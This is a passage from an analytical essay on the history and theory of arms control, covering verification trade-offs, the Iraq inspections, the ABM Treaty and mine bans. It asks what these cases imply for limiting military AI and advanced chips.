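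The last step is less well supported. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains Iraq's behaviour differently. Iraq's leaders had lied about their weapons, and each new admission made the end of sanctions less likely, but continued denial did not end the sanctions either. The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar on this research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, but officials went on acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. A guarantee that inspectors would pass no secrets to the CIA would not have solved either problem.

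The invasion may also have had other motives. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, describes how historians disagree about them. A "security school" holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove the threat from Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, while a "hegemony school" holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. Inspections that convincingly showed Iraq had disarmed might have prevented the war if the security school is right, but might have made little difference if the hegemony school is.

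Iraq also departs from the model's assumption that each state knows what the other has to gain and lose. In the model, the monitor therefore understands why its rival might refuse inspections. American officials mostly did not understand how much inspections threatened Saddam, and they took his resistance as a sign of guilt. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but no one outside the country was convinced.

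Iraq was not a major power, and it was under sanctions after losing a war. Its case is good evidence that a government may reject inspections for fear of what they will expose, but we can infer little from it about whether an undefeated major power would give up an essential weapon if inspections were safe.

### How much arming the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. The cases are therefore major ones, but the figure does not establish how much of that spending the trade-off caused or how much safer monitoring would have saved. They conclude only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of the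 failures to control arms.

Some of Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from private assessments. They report that in 1951 CIA analysts studied a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to count and verify each other's forces, and called the aims of limiting American risk and forcing Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory". The analysts also judged that the Soviet Union would gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, because it knew little about the American programme, while the United States would gain more from a general look inside a closed society. A Soviet disarmament proposal in 1959 raised the similar problem that inspectors who arrived before disarmament was complete might collect information they could use against the host country.

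Public positions are less reliable. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has a scale for how severe the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is. A historian who knows that negotiations failed can nearly always find an official who worried about secrets. Internal documents only partly solve this problem. Governments can also change their minds about how dangerous inspections are. Soviet leaders rejected intrusive inspections of their missile plants in the early 1980s but accepted them in 1987, partly because they had come to suspect that their generals were hiding incompetence more than protecting military secrets.

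Coe and Vaynman treat domestic politics as a secondary factor. In their account, hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much damage it would do, so if inspections exposed nothing sensitive, a government could agree to whatever monitoring its hawks demanded. This assumes that hawks oppose a treaty only because they doubt its verification, but hawks who want military superiority might oppose even a perfectly monitored limit. Coe and Vaynman reply that these hawks should still want superiority as cheaply as possible, but a leader who expects to win a race has no reason to accept a deal that preserves equality.

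### Agreements with no oversight

Many arms agreements have no arrangements for checking compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how states were supposed to show compliance. In the strictest group, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. In the next, states report on themselves. Other agreements only let parties raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. That figure is close to Coe and Vaynman's only by coincidence, because theirs measures money rather than agreements. The study came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, so its categories are a first attempt.

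This finding is compatible with the theory, because Coe and Vaynman expect agreements without inspections whenever states can see enough by themselves. Governments can use satellites and spies even if a treaty doesn't mention them. Other unmonitored agreements may have worked because states had little to gain by breaking them. The Uppsala categories describe what a treaty provides for, not how well states could watch each other or what they would have gained by cheating, so they can't show which explanation is right.

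Coe and Vaynman's theory has trouble explaining agreements that covered weapons worth having but that nobody could monitor. The most important possible example is the 1972 ban on germ weapons. The major powers signed it without inspections, even though work on germ weapons is easy to hide and looks much like medical research. The theory can account for this only if governments saw little to gain from cheating, most likely because they already had something better. It therefore depends on the no-substitute view to explain why monitoring did not matter in this case.

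The timing of agreements is harder to explain this way. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, but the risk of exposing military secrets did not change that suddenly. They think verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman think good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, but the sudden stop suggests that political relations affect whether states will accept monitoring at all.

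### When politics opens the way

Vaynman's later work, *Enemies in Agreement*, addresses this gap. It argues that political upheaval inside a country makes arms agreements more likely because it leaves the country's rivals unsure how it will behave. The upheaval may be a change of leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests. It is enough for the rivals to become less sure of their earlier beliefs, even if they do not think the new leaders are friendlier.

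Uncertainty about a rival leads hostile states towards agreements with intensive monitoring, because it can make the risk worth taking. Suppose a deal is worth 4 to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 9 without inspections or 1 with them. Inspections also expose secrets, a further loss of 1 whether or not the rival cheats. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat expects to lose 1.5 from a deal with inspections, so it refuses. If upheaval in the rival country lowers that probability to 50 per cent, the government expects to gain 0.5 from the same deal, but would still expect to lose 2.5 from one without inspections. Vaynman's main example is the 1987 missile treaty, negotiated while Washington was unsure what to make of Mikhail Gorbachev.

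Friendlier states, by contrast, can do without a formal agreement and the burden of monitoring if they already trust each other to show restraint. When upheaval makes one of them less predictable, the others want some protection, so the states sign an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, on which the book builds, tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Agreements were more likely when there was a change of leadership or public unrest, after controlling for other influences. The amount of monitoring in an agreement depended on the states' previous relations. This evidence is broader than a few case studies, but a statistical link cannot show what the negotiators were thinking. Unrest might also make agreements more likely by leaving a government short of money for weapons, whatever its rivals believed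 about it.

In the 2020 model, each state knows how much its rival would gain by cheating, so the prospects for a deal change only when the weapons, the monitoring or the stakes change. If Vaynman's book is right about upheaval, two rivals could reject a deal for years and then accept it because their estimates of each other had changed, even though the weapon and the means of monitoring it had stayed the same. Those estimates could change back after the rivals signed.

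## The view that restraint is common enough to build on

In a 2022 report for CNAS and a shorter article the next year, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on a handful of conditions, some of which governments can influence in advance. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, adds that states have held back from many more technologies than most histories record.

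### Desirability and feasibility

The criteria adapt two earlier lists by legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts looked at a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies had deployed it, whether field hospitals could treat its wounds, how much it disrupted the existing order and how notorious it was. Crootof's eight conditions for a successful ban include a narrow, clear rule and support from the states that make or use the weapon. According to CNAS, both scholars treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Crootof also thinks a weapon is hard to ban if nothing else can achieve the same goal, which is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues argue.

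Scharre and Lamberth sort such factors into two groups. The first, desirability, is whether states want a limit at all. Each government weighs how much it wants the weapon for its own forces against how much it wants to stop its enemies from using it. A weapon has high military value if it is effective, does something no other weapon can do or gives a decisive advantage. Scharre and Lamberth set this value against the weapon's "horribleness", which covers needless suffering for soldiers, harm to civilians, the risk of an arms race or a surprise attack, and threats to the political order. Horribleness alone is not enough to make states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, but their owners keep them because they are uniquely effective.

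Feasibility is whether a limit that states want can last. It has four parts:

- **A clear line.** Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises endless questions about how much, where and against whom.
- **The ability to comply.** Governments control their forces imperfectly, so a rule that a lost pilot can break by mistake is fragile.
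- **The ability to check.** Each side needs some way to see whether the other is complying, though not necessarily inspections.
- **The number of states needed.** Two superpowers can agree more easily than twenty countries that all have the weapon.

Strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. The American–Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

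Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept to unwritten understandings. Fear of retaliation matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties still helped by making clear to both sides what restraint to expect.

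The criteria do not specify how to weigh one factor against another, such as horror against military value, so they explain past outcomes more easily than they predict new ones.

### What the historical appendix finds

The evidence is a set of case studies and a summary table from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis at King's College London. The table has 44 entries, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. An attempt to limit a weapon counts as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used. CNAS published no totals, so the totals below are counted from its verdicts.

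| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers; weapons in Antarctica; caps on nuclear weapons and launchers |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 | Non-Proliferation Treaty; Biological Weapons Convention |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 6 | Interwar naval limits; missile defences; intermediate-range missiles |
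| Failed | 6 | Crossbows; bombing of undefended cities; submarine warfare |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient rules on arrows and concealed weapons |

By this count, 25 of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, about three in five, mostly or fully succeeded. That proportion depends heavily on how one groups the cases. One entry covers five nuclear agreements from SALT I to New START, while chemical weapons appear in several entries. The report also gives no rule for choosing cases, and proposed limits that no government took up are easy to miss. The figure is therefore not a success rate for arms control in general.

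The entries also differ in how much states had to give up. Of the 16 clear successes, 14 restricted only the use, possession, deployment or number of weapons. The other two are regional nuclear-free zones, which no major power belongs to, and Japan's near-abandonment of firearms from 1607 to 1867. Japan's rulers had just ended a long civil war and faced weak neighbours, so they had almost no battles in which to use guns. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, Japan had modernised its forces.

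Of the nine general successes, only the limits on nuclear testing and the bans on germ and chemical weapons restricted what the major powers themselves could develop. The appendix is good evidence that states often restrain themselves, but most of its successes do not contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Lasers, bombers and submarines

In the early 1990s, governments began to worry that armies would soon be able to field lasers that permanently blinded soldiers. They adopted the 1995 protocol as a pre-emptive ban, and by 2022 no army had fielded such a laser. The drafters defined the weapon by its intended effect rather than by technical features such as power, so the ban did not depend on predicting how lasers would develop. CNAS admits that the reasoning is odd, since the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemies but not to blind them.

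Blinding lasers had some military value, and many armies could have built them, but they were not essential. The protocol still allowed lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, which have much the same effect on the battlefield.

Attempts to protect cities from bombing went much worse. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all agreed to President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany immediately bombed Warsaw, arguing that the law protected only undefended cities and Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and kept any decision to bomb its civilians for himself.

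Britain at first avoided targets on German soil, but began to attack them after German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam in 1940. That August, several German crews got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany launched the Blitz, and both sides gave up restraint.

CNAS blames the rule more than the weapon. Bombing military targets was legal under the rule, but many were in cities and the bombs were very inaccurate, so neither side could reliably tell a mistake from deliberate escalation.

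The weapon's value probably mattered too. Hugh Trenchard, who had led the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to material, and Britain invested heavily in long-range bombers. After France fell in June 1940, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany. CNAS finds no evidence that British or German leaders expected bombing to bring a quick surrender, but a government can consider a weapon essential without expecting it to win the war quickly. The British government clearly considered bombers essential, though it is less clear that it considered bombing civilians essential.

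Under the rules, a submarine, like any warship, had to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. Submarine crews could hardly do this, because a submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell and had no room for the other ship's crew. German submarines largely obeyed at the start of the First World War, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

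Germany alternated between attacks and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to break the stalemate. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules. When the next war began, Germany ordered its submarines to follow them but relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

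Submarines were close to essential for Germany. Britain's surface fleet was much stronger, and Germany had no other weapon that could do as much damage to British trade.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on bombers and submarines might have lasted longer than rules about how to use them. But governments often write complicated rules because they want to keep the weapon. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. If states accept simple bans mainly on weapons they can spare, simple bans will have a better record even if simplicity contributes little. We can't tell from the laser ban whether simplicity matters, because its rule was clear and armies could also do without the weapon.

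### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines show more directly what a simple rule can achieve. A 1980 protocol let armies use mines if they kept them away from civilians, for example by marking minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries. Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban, and 122 states signed one in 1997. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines since its signing.

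Many of the same campaigners later won a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Commonly, between 5 and 15 per cent of these bombs fail to explode on landing and can kill civilians years later. The 2008 convention appears to ban the weapon outright, but its definition exempts several types that some governments wanted to keep. CNAS considers this good drafting, because the seemingly simple ban stigmatises the weapon while the exceptions make agreement possible.

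The bans may have influenced even the major powers that did not join them. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. But that influence has limits. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024.

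Some members have also reconsidered. Lithuania left the cluster-munitions convention in March 2025. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

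Scharre and Lamberth had already suggested in 2022 that many countries gave up mines after the Cold War because they were not using them anyway, and that a threat from Russia could change their minds. The five countries that left are not major powers, and all belong to NATO. They left despite American protection, which suggests that even a popular ban can lose members once they think they need the weapon. Most members face no such threat and have stayed.

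### Norms, experts and weapons that nobody built

In a 2019 article on what nuclear history implies for military AI, Maas argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can start the process of arms control. Such experts can persuade governments to see a new technology as a shared danger, which gives negotiators a common starting point. When states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but today there are nine.

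Norms are only one possible reason why so few countries have nuclear weapons. The weapons are also hard to build, and American protection made them less necessary for many countries. The treaty's success is evidence about non-proliferation, not about limits on the major powers themselves.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, points out that this route to cooperation requires letting small, informal groups of like-minded states or experts set the norms, even if the result is a patchwork of rules. But norms developed among like-minded countries may not bind their rivals.

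Maas makes a broader argument about what historians notice in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which lists technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never went beyond the design stage. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Maas has since described a survey of about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study.

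Restraint may look rarer than it was because people remember new weapons and broken treaties better than cancelled projects. Historians may also assume that governments abandoned a technology only because it could never have worked, and so miss cases of deliberate restraint.

One objection is that governments dropped many of these technologies because they were unattractive. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous, and long-range missiles could reach the same targets without them. The United States put millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. Both cases fit the claim that states give up what they can replace. Some of the essay's civilian examples do not involve restraint. For example, weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733 because nobody had thought of it.

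Maas concedes part of this, writing that in some cases governments did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others they stopped because of political infighting or instability, and in a few because of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion. Those few cases matter most, since a government that expected a weapon to work and stopped for another reason did restrain itself. The survey also doesn't estimate how many comparable technologies states went on to build, and without that, even 160 cases of restraint would not show that restraint is common.

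AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* offers some evidence that states and companies hold back from attractive technologies. Jeffrey Heninger examined three that promised hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars in value but were pursued slowly or not at all. Social norms could be a strong deterrent, especially when backed by enforceable regulation, and scientists had unusual influence. However, it was unclear who could have captured the value, so any one party may have had far less to gain than the totals suggest. Restraint is harder with a decisive weapon because the state that builds it gets the advantage for itself.

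### Which military uses of AI could be limited

Lamberth and Scharre rule out a general ban on military AI because it would fail most of their feasibility tests. "No AI" is not a clear line, since people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for routine tasks such as predicting when equipment will need repair. They compare such a ban to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry, under which it would have been unclear whether civilian railways could carry troops. Too many countries and companies have the technology for a ban to work. Software is hard to check, because a missile can look the same whatever code it runs, and a state could install forbidden code after the inspectors left.

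They see better prospects for limits on things a rival can observe. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, just as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, using the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. By contrast, a rival probably could not see whether a state was keeping a limit on AI in nuclear command.

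Maas is sceptical of another popular safeguard, the promise to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", which arise from a system's complexity even when people supervise it. States might therefore keep the promise without making their weapons safe.

The major powers would give up little by accepting the easiest of these limits. An agreement on the behaviour of autonomous ships, for example, would not stop anyone from building them. A ban on small armed drones would require them to give up much more now than when CNAS suggested it in 2022, because Russia and Ukraine have since made such drones central to their war. This fits the CNAS report's warning that a technology becomes harder to restrict once armed forces depend on it.

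Scharre and Lamberth argue that modest first steps are worthwhile because agreements build on one another, as the ban on cluster munitions built on the ban on mines. They note that it took the leading military powers more than 15 meetings between 1868 and 1938 to achieve even modest results. But a series of easy agreements does not necessarily lead to a hard one.

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay is also cautious about expecting similar restraint with AI. States found it easier to abandon projects that took many years, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, and AI mostly lacks these features.

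Lamberth and Scharre's most far-reaching idea is to restrict the specialised chips needed to train advanced models, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. In their 2023 article, however, they mainly propose that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips and its ability to make them. American companies would have to report large training runs and protect their models from theft, but they propose no limit on how much computing power those companies could use.

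## The view that powers sign limits that favour them

One school of thought holds that in most arms control, governments seek limits that constrain their rivals more than themselves, and leave a treaty when it stops serving their interests. An American plan that restricted China's chips but left American companies free to train models of any size would favour the United States in this way.

### Competition by treaty

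Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces quarrels over arms control to quarrels over what causes war.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What a treaty should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers and military lobbies | Shrink arsenals and weaken the groups that profit from them |
| Stability | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Limit those weapons permanently |
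| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep such states weaker than peaceful ones, for as long as the treaty helps |

Governments rarely negotiate limits for just one purpose. Their officials disagree, and a treaty needs support from several camps, so successful agreements tend to serve more than one.

Military advantage is relative, so it is odd that two rivals would both sign a treaty to gain it. Maurer describes several ways this can happen. One government may trick the other, or a weak leader may accept poor terms to be popular at home. Each side may also gain in a different way. In 1922 Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, which in return agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Finally, each side may expect the treaty to help it more in the long run.

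Competitors can also agree to a limit to avoid the expense of a race. Suppose each side spends 3 on a race that gives the winner an advantage worth 5 and sets the loser back by 5. A leader who is sure of winning expects to gain 2 from racing, while the laggard expects to lose 8. A plain cap leaves both at 0, so the leader will refuse it unless the laggard also concedes something worth more than 2. The laggard would do better to concede anything worth less than 8 than to race. If both sides are sure of winning, each expects to gain 2 from racing, so neither will accept a plain cap or offer a concession to get one.

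Péczeli (2024) argues in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages and stay competitive in military technology. Russia and China, however, are now unlikely to accept American proposals while they remain overconfident that they can outcompete the United States. Péczeli adds that treaties often record decisions governments have already made. For example, tight budgets were limiting American, British and Japanese shipbuilding before the naval conference of 1921–22 began.

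### What the 1972 treaty allowed and forbade

Maurer tests the idea on the 1972 American–Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guided them.

Supporters of the treaty wanted to ban missile defences because they feared that a country with good ones might strike first and count on stopping its rival's weakened retaliation. The rival would then want more missiles to overwhelm those defences, and might fire them early in a crisis.

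The treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory. Each could defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota.

The treaty also restricted what engineers could work on. Neither side could "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The ban also covered launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Work on fixed, land-based systems could continue at agreed test ranges, with up to 15 launchers, and the treaty did not restrict research short of testing. The ABM Treaty was therefore more than a cap on finished weapons, although Emery-Xu and colleagues classify it as one.

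Each side relied on its own satellites and other national technical means to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with these systems. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

### What each side hoped to gain

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for talks on missile defence. Johnson hoped at least to prevent a rise in military budgets, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* describes Kosygin as "still shocked" by a speech in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

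The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow while Johnson was holding back. By 1970 their positions had reversed. President Richard Nixon had proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard, and *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes Soviet negotiators pressing for a treaty to limit the technologically advanced American defences. This fits the idea that governments want limits where a rival is ahead, although Soviet leaders may also have changed their minds about whether defence was worthwhile.

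Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and only the vice-president's casting vote saved it. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would fund.

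American negotiators proposed very low limits on missile defences in April 1970, and the Soviet delegation quickly accepted the principle. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, suggests that the White House may have expected a refusal, which would have helped it get more money from Congress. When Congress seemed more willing to fund defences for missile fields, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, which Soviet negotiators found absurd. The Americans retreated to three to one, then two to one, and finally equal numbers.

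Laird and Packard still got much of what they wanted. A total ban would have been easier to verify, but they had opposed it because they wanted to keep testing and gain experience with a working site. Pentagon and White House officials also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary. On future weapons, Nixon told the negotiators to seek a ban on mobile and space-based systems but to leave room for work on fixed, land-based lasers. He also forbade them to discuss such systems in detail because that might reveal American interest.

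The Soviet Union avoided a contest in a field where American technology was stronger, though Maurer cautions that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited. American motives were mixed. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a permanent ban on what they saw as a dangerous technology. Nixon needed a diplomatic success during the Vietnam War and wanted the companion SALT I agreement to cap Soviet offensive missiles.

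### Whether missile defence worked well enough to matter

Officials at the time had serious doubts about the systems they were negotiating over. In January 1971 White House staff reported an estimate that, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979, only about ten more of America's roughly one thousand Minuteman missiles would survive with four Safeguard sites than with no defence. In August 1970 CIA analysts had written that the Soviet Union had scaled back its plans for Moscow, probably because it realised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defence. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for the American missile-defence sites he was demanding.

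These documents are better evidence than the later judgement that Emery-Xu and colleagues quote. They suggest that neither government gave up a defence it needed.

Future missile defence is a harder case. Laird and Packard valued it enough to risk some Soviet cheating to keep testing. Yet Packard supported the ban on mobile and space-based systems over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kissinger thought that futuristic defences would not become an operational problem until the 1980s, and a government loses much less by giving up a weapon that nobody can build for ten years than by giving up one it already has.

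The treaty may hardly have restrained American deployment for some years. Congress soon closed the North Dakota site, which left the United States well below the treaty's limit.

The limits on development began to matter under President Ronald Reagan, whose Strategic Defense Initiative explored space-based defences. In October 1985 the administration announced a broader interpretation of the treaty, under which it could test them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Soviet Union, several NATO allies and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, all objected. Secretary of State George Shultz then promised to keep to the narrower interpretation, but said it permitted every test the United States had planned. Reagan complained that the narrower interpretation could set the programme back. Maurer thinks the new technologies were too immature to test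 or deploy anyway, so the treaty may have delayed little.

### The American withdrawal

By the late 1990s many American conservatives believed that missile defence was ready for serious testing and deployment. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit a limited system, but Russia refused. Burr reports that in the autumn of 2001 President George W. Bush's administration postponed tests that might have violated the treaty. The postponement is the clearest sign that the treaty changed what the United States did, but it was short.

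Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed, that relations with Russia had become cooperative, and that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. Just over a week before the announcement, a test interceptor hit its target for the third time, according to PBS (2001). Russian president Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia, as Boese reported in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

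Sceptics think the timing is enough to prove their point. The United States accepted the limit when missile defence barely worked and withdrew when it began to work. Maurer does not regard the withdrawal as a betrayal of the treaty, because the Pentagon's leaders had always seen the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployment until American technology and politics were ready.

The threat had changed as well as the technology. A defence that could stop a handful of missiles was almost useless against the Soviet arsenal but could be valuable against North Korea's. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2002) described the new task as defence against "limited missile attacks". Interceptors improved, Russia weakened and new enemies emerged at about the same time, so we cannot conclude from this case that better technology alone would have ended the treaty.

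The treaty's defenders point out that its limits lasted nearly thirty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. According to an official American account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, both governments judged in 1977 that the treaty was working and serving their security. The Wilson Center credits the 1972 agreements with laying the foundations for later cooperation on strategic arms.

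The record on cheating supports both camps, because a major power did break the treaty, but its rival caught the violation before the cheater gained a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

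Kissinger told Congress in 1972 that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. That hope largely failed, as both countries went on to add thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile, which neither 1972 agreement prevented. Supporters of the limits can reply that the build-up might have been larger if each side had also had to overcome a nationwide missile defence, but nobody can test that.

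### The case against any deal with a hostile rival

Some American sceptics draw a harsher conclusion from this history than Maurer does. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that meaningful limits require shared aims. He says the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are arming to do so. In his view, states with compatible aims don't need arms control, and the United States can't reach an agreement that helps it with states whose aims oppose its own. He says Moscow signed the ABM Treaty to stop American progress in a field where the Soviets lagged, then carried out its greatest build-up of missiles able to attack American forces.

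Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply the argument to AI. They argue that China favours limits partly because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also think China favours limits because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold the United States to a treaty while the Communist Party would ignore it. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of their section on the current state of AI and that they then edited it.

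They also think AI is unsuited to a cap, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, and there is nothing for an inspector to count. They put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They argue that the United States should instead move as fast as possible and use export controls to deny China the means to compete.

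The warning about unequal enforcement is serious because a limit that binds only the party with independent courts is worse for that party than no limit. The warning matters most where violations are hard to detect, and a forbidden training run would be much harder to detect than the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The claim that rivals with opposed aims can never reach a useful agreement is weaker. American and Soviet aims were sharply opposed, but both governments could believe they were gaining from the ABM Treaty because they valued different things and expected different futures. Trachtenberg sees the treaty as a Soviet success, while Pentagon hawks expected it to work to America's advantage. Cameron adds that the superpowers also had shared interests, including limiting the number of new nuclear powers and reducing the risk of war.

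A treaty signed for advantage is still restraint if it stops both sides from doing something they would otherwise do. A limit on interceptors is the same whatever a government's motive for signing, but the motive affects how long the limit is likely to last, because a party that signed for advantage will reconsider when the advantage disappears.

Dodge and Hochberg's own estimates also suggest a reason to negotiate, since they cite a half-life of five to ten years for Western control over key inputs to AI. A power that expects its lead to shrink might do better to trade some of it away while China would still make concessions to get a limit. Péczeli describes a similar strategy of gaining a lead and then negotiating from strength, but warns that voters may not like paying for an advantage only to bargain it away.

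### What this view predicts for AI

If governments sign only limits that favour them, the country ahead in AI should resist a cap on development and the country behind should propose one. Events fit the first prediction better than the second. Vice-President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Five months later China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. As Dodge and Hochberg describe it, however, the plan offered joint governance and technology sharing, which would help the country behind without capping any country's development.

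Rival powers should find it easier to agree on rules that bind others than on rules that bind themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because, in Cameron's account, new nuclear states would have reduced their influence. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep dangerous AI from smaller states or terrorists, even if they agreed on no limits for themselves.

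Where major powers do limit themselves, they should start with things they have already decided not to do. Péczeli gives American examples from other fields, such as the decision not to put nuclear warheads on hypersonic weapons, and recommends guardrails against the most destabilising uses of new technologies instead of limits on developing them. Powers could also bargain across fields. The United States leads in making advanced chips, while Russia and China can expand their nuclear forces faster, so each side has something the other would like to restrain.

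On this view, a cap on AI development becomes more likely if the leader cannot fully use its lead, as when the Senate nearly refused to fund Safeguard. Even then, the ABM Treaty suggests that the leader would insist on freedom to do research and an easy way to withdraw. The view would be hard to defend if a government that expected to win the race, and had the money and public support to run it, still accepted a cap on its own AI development without getting anything comparable in return.

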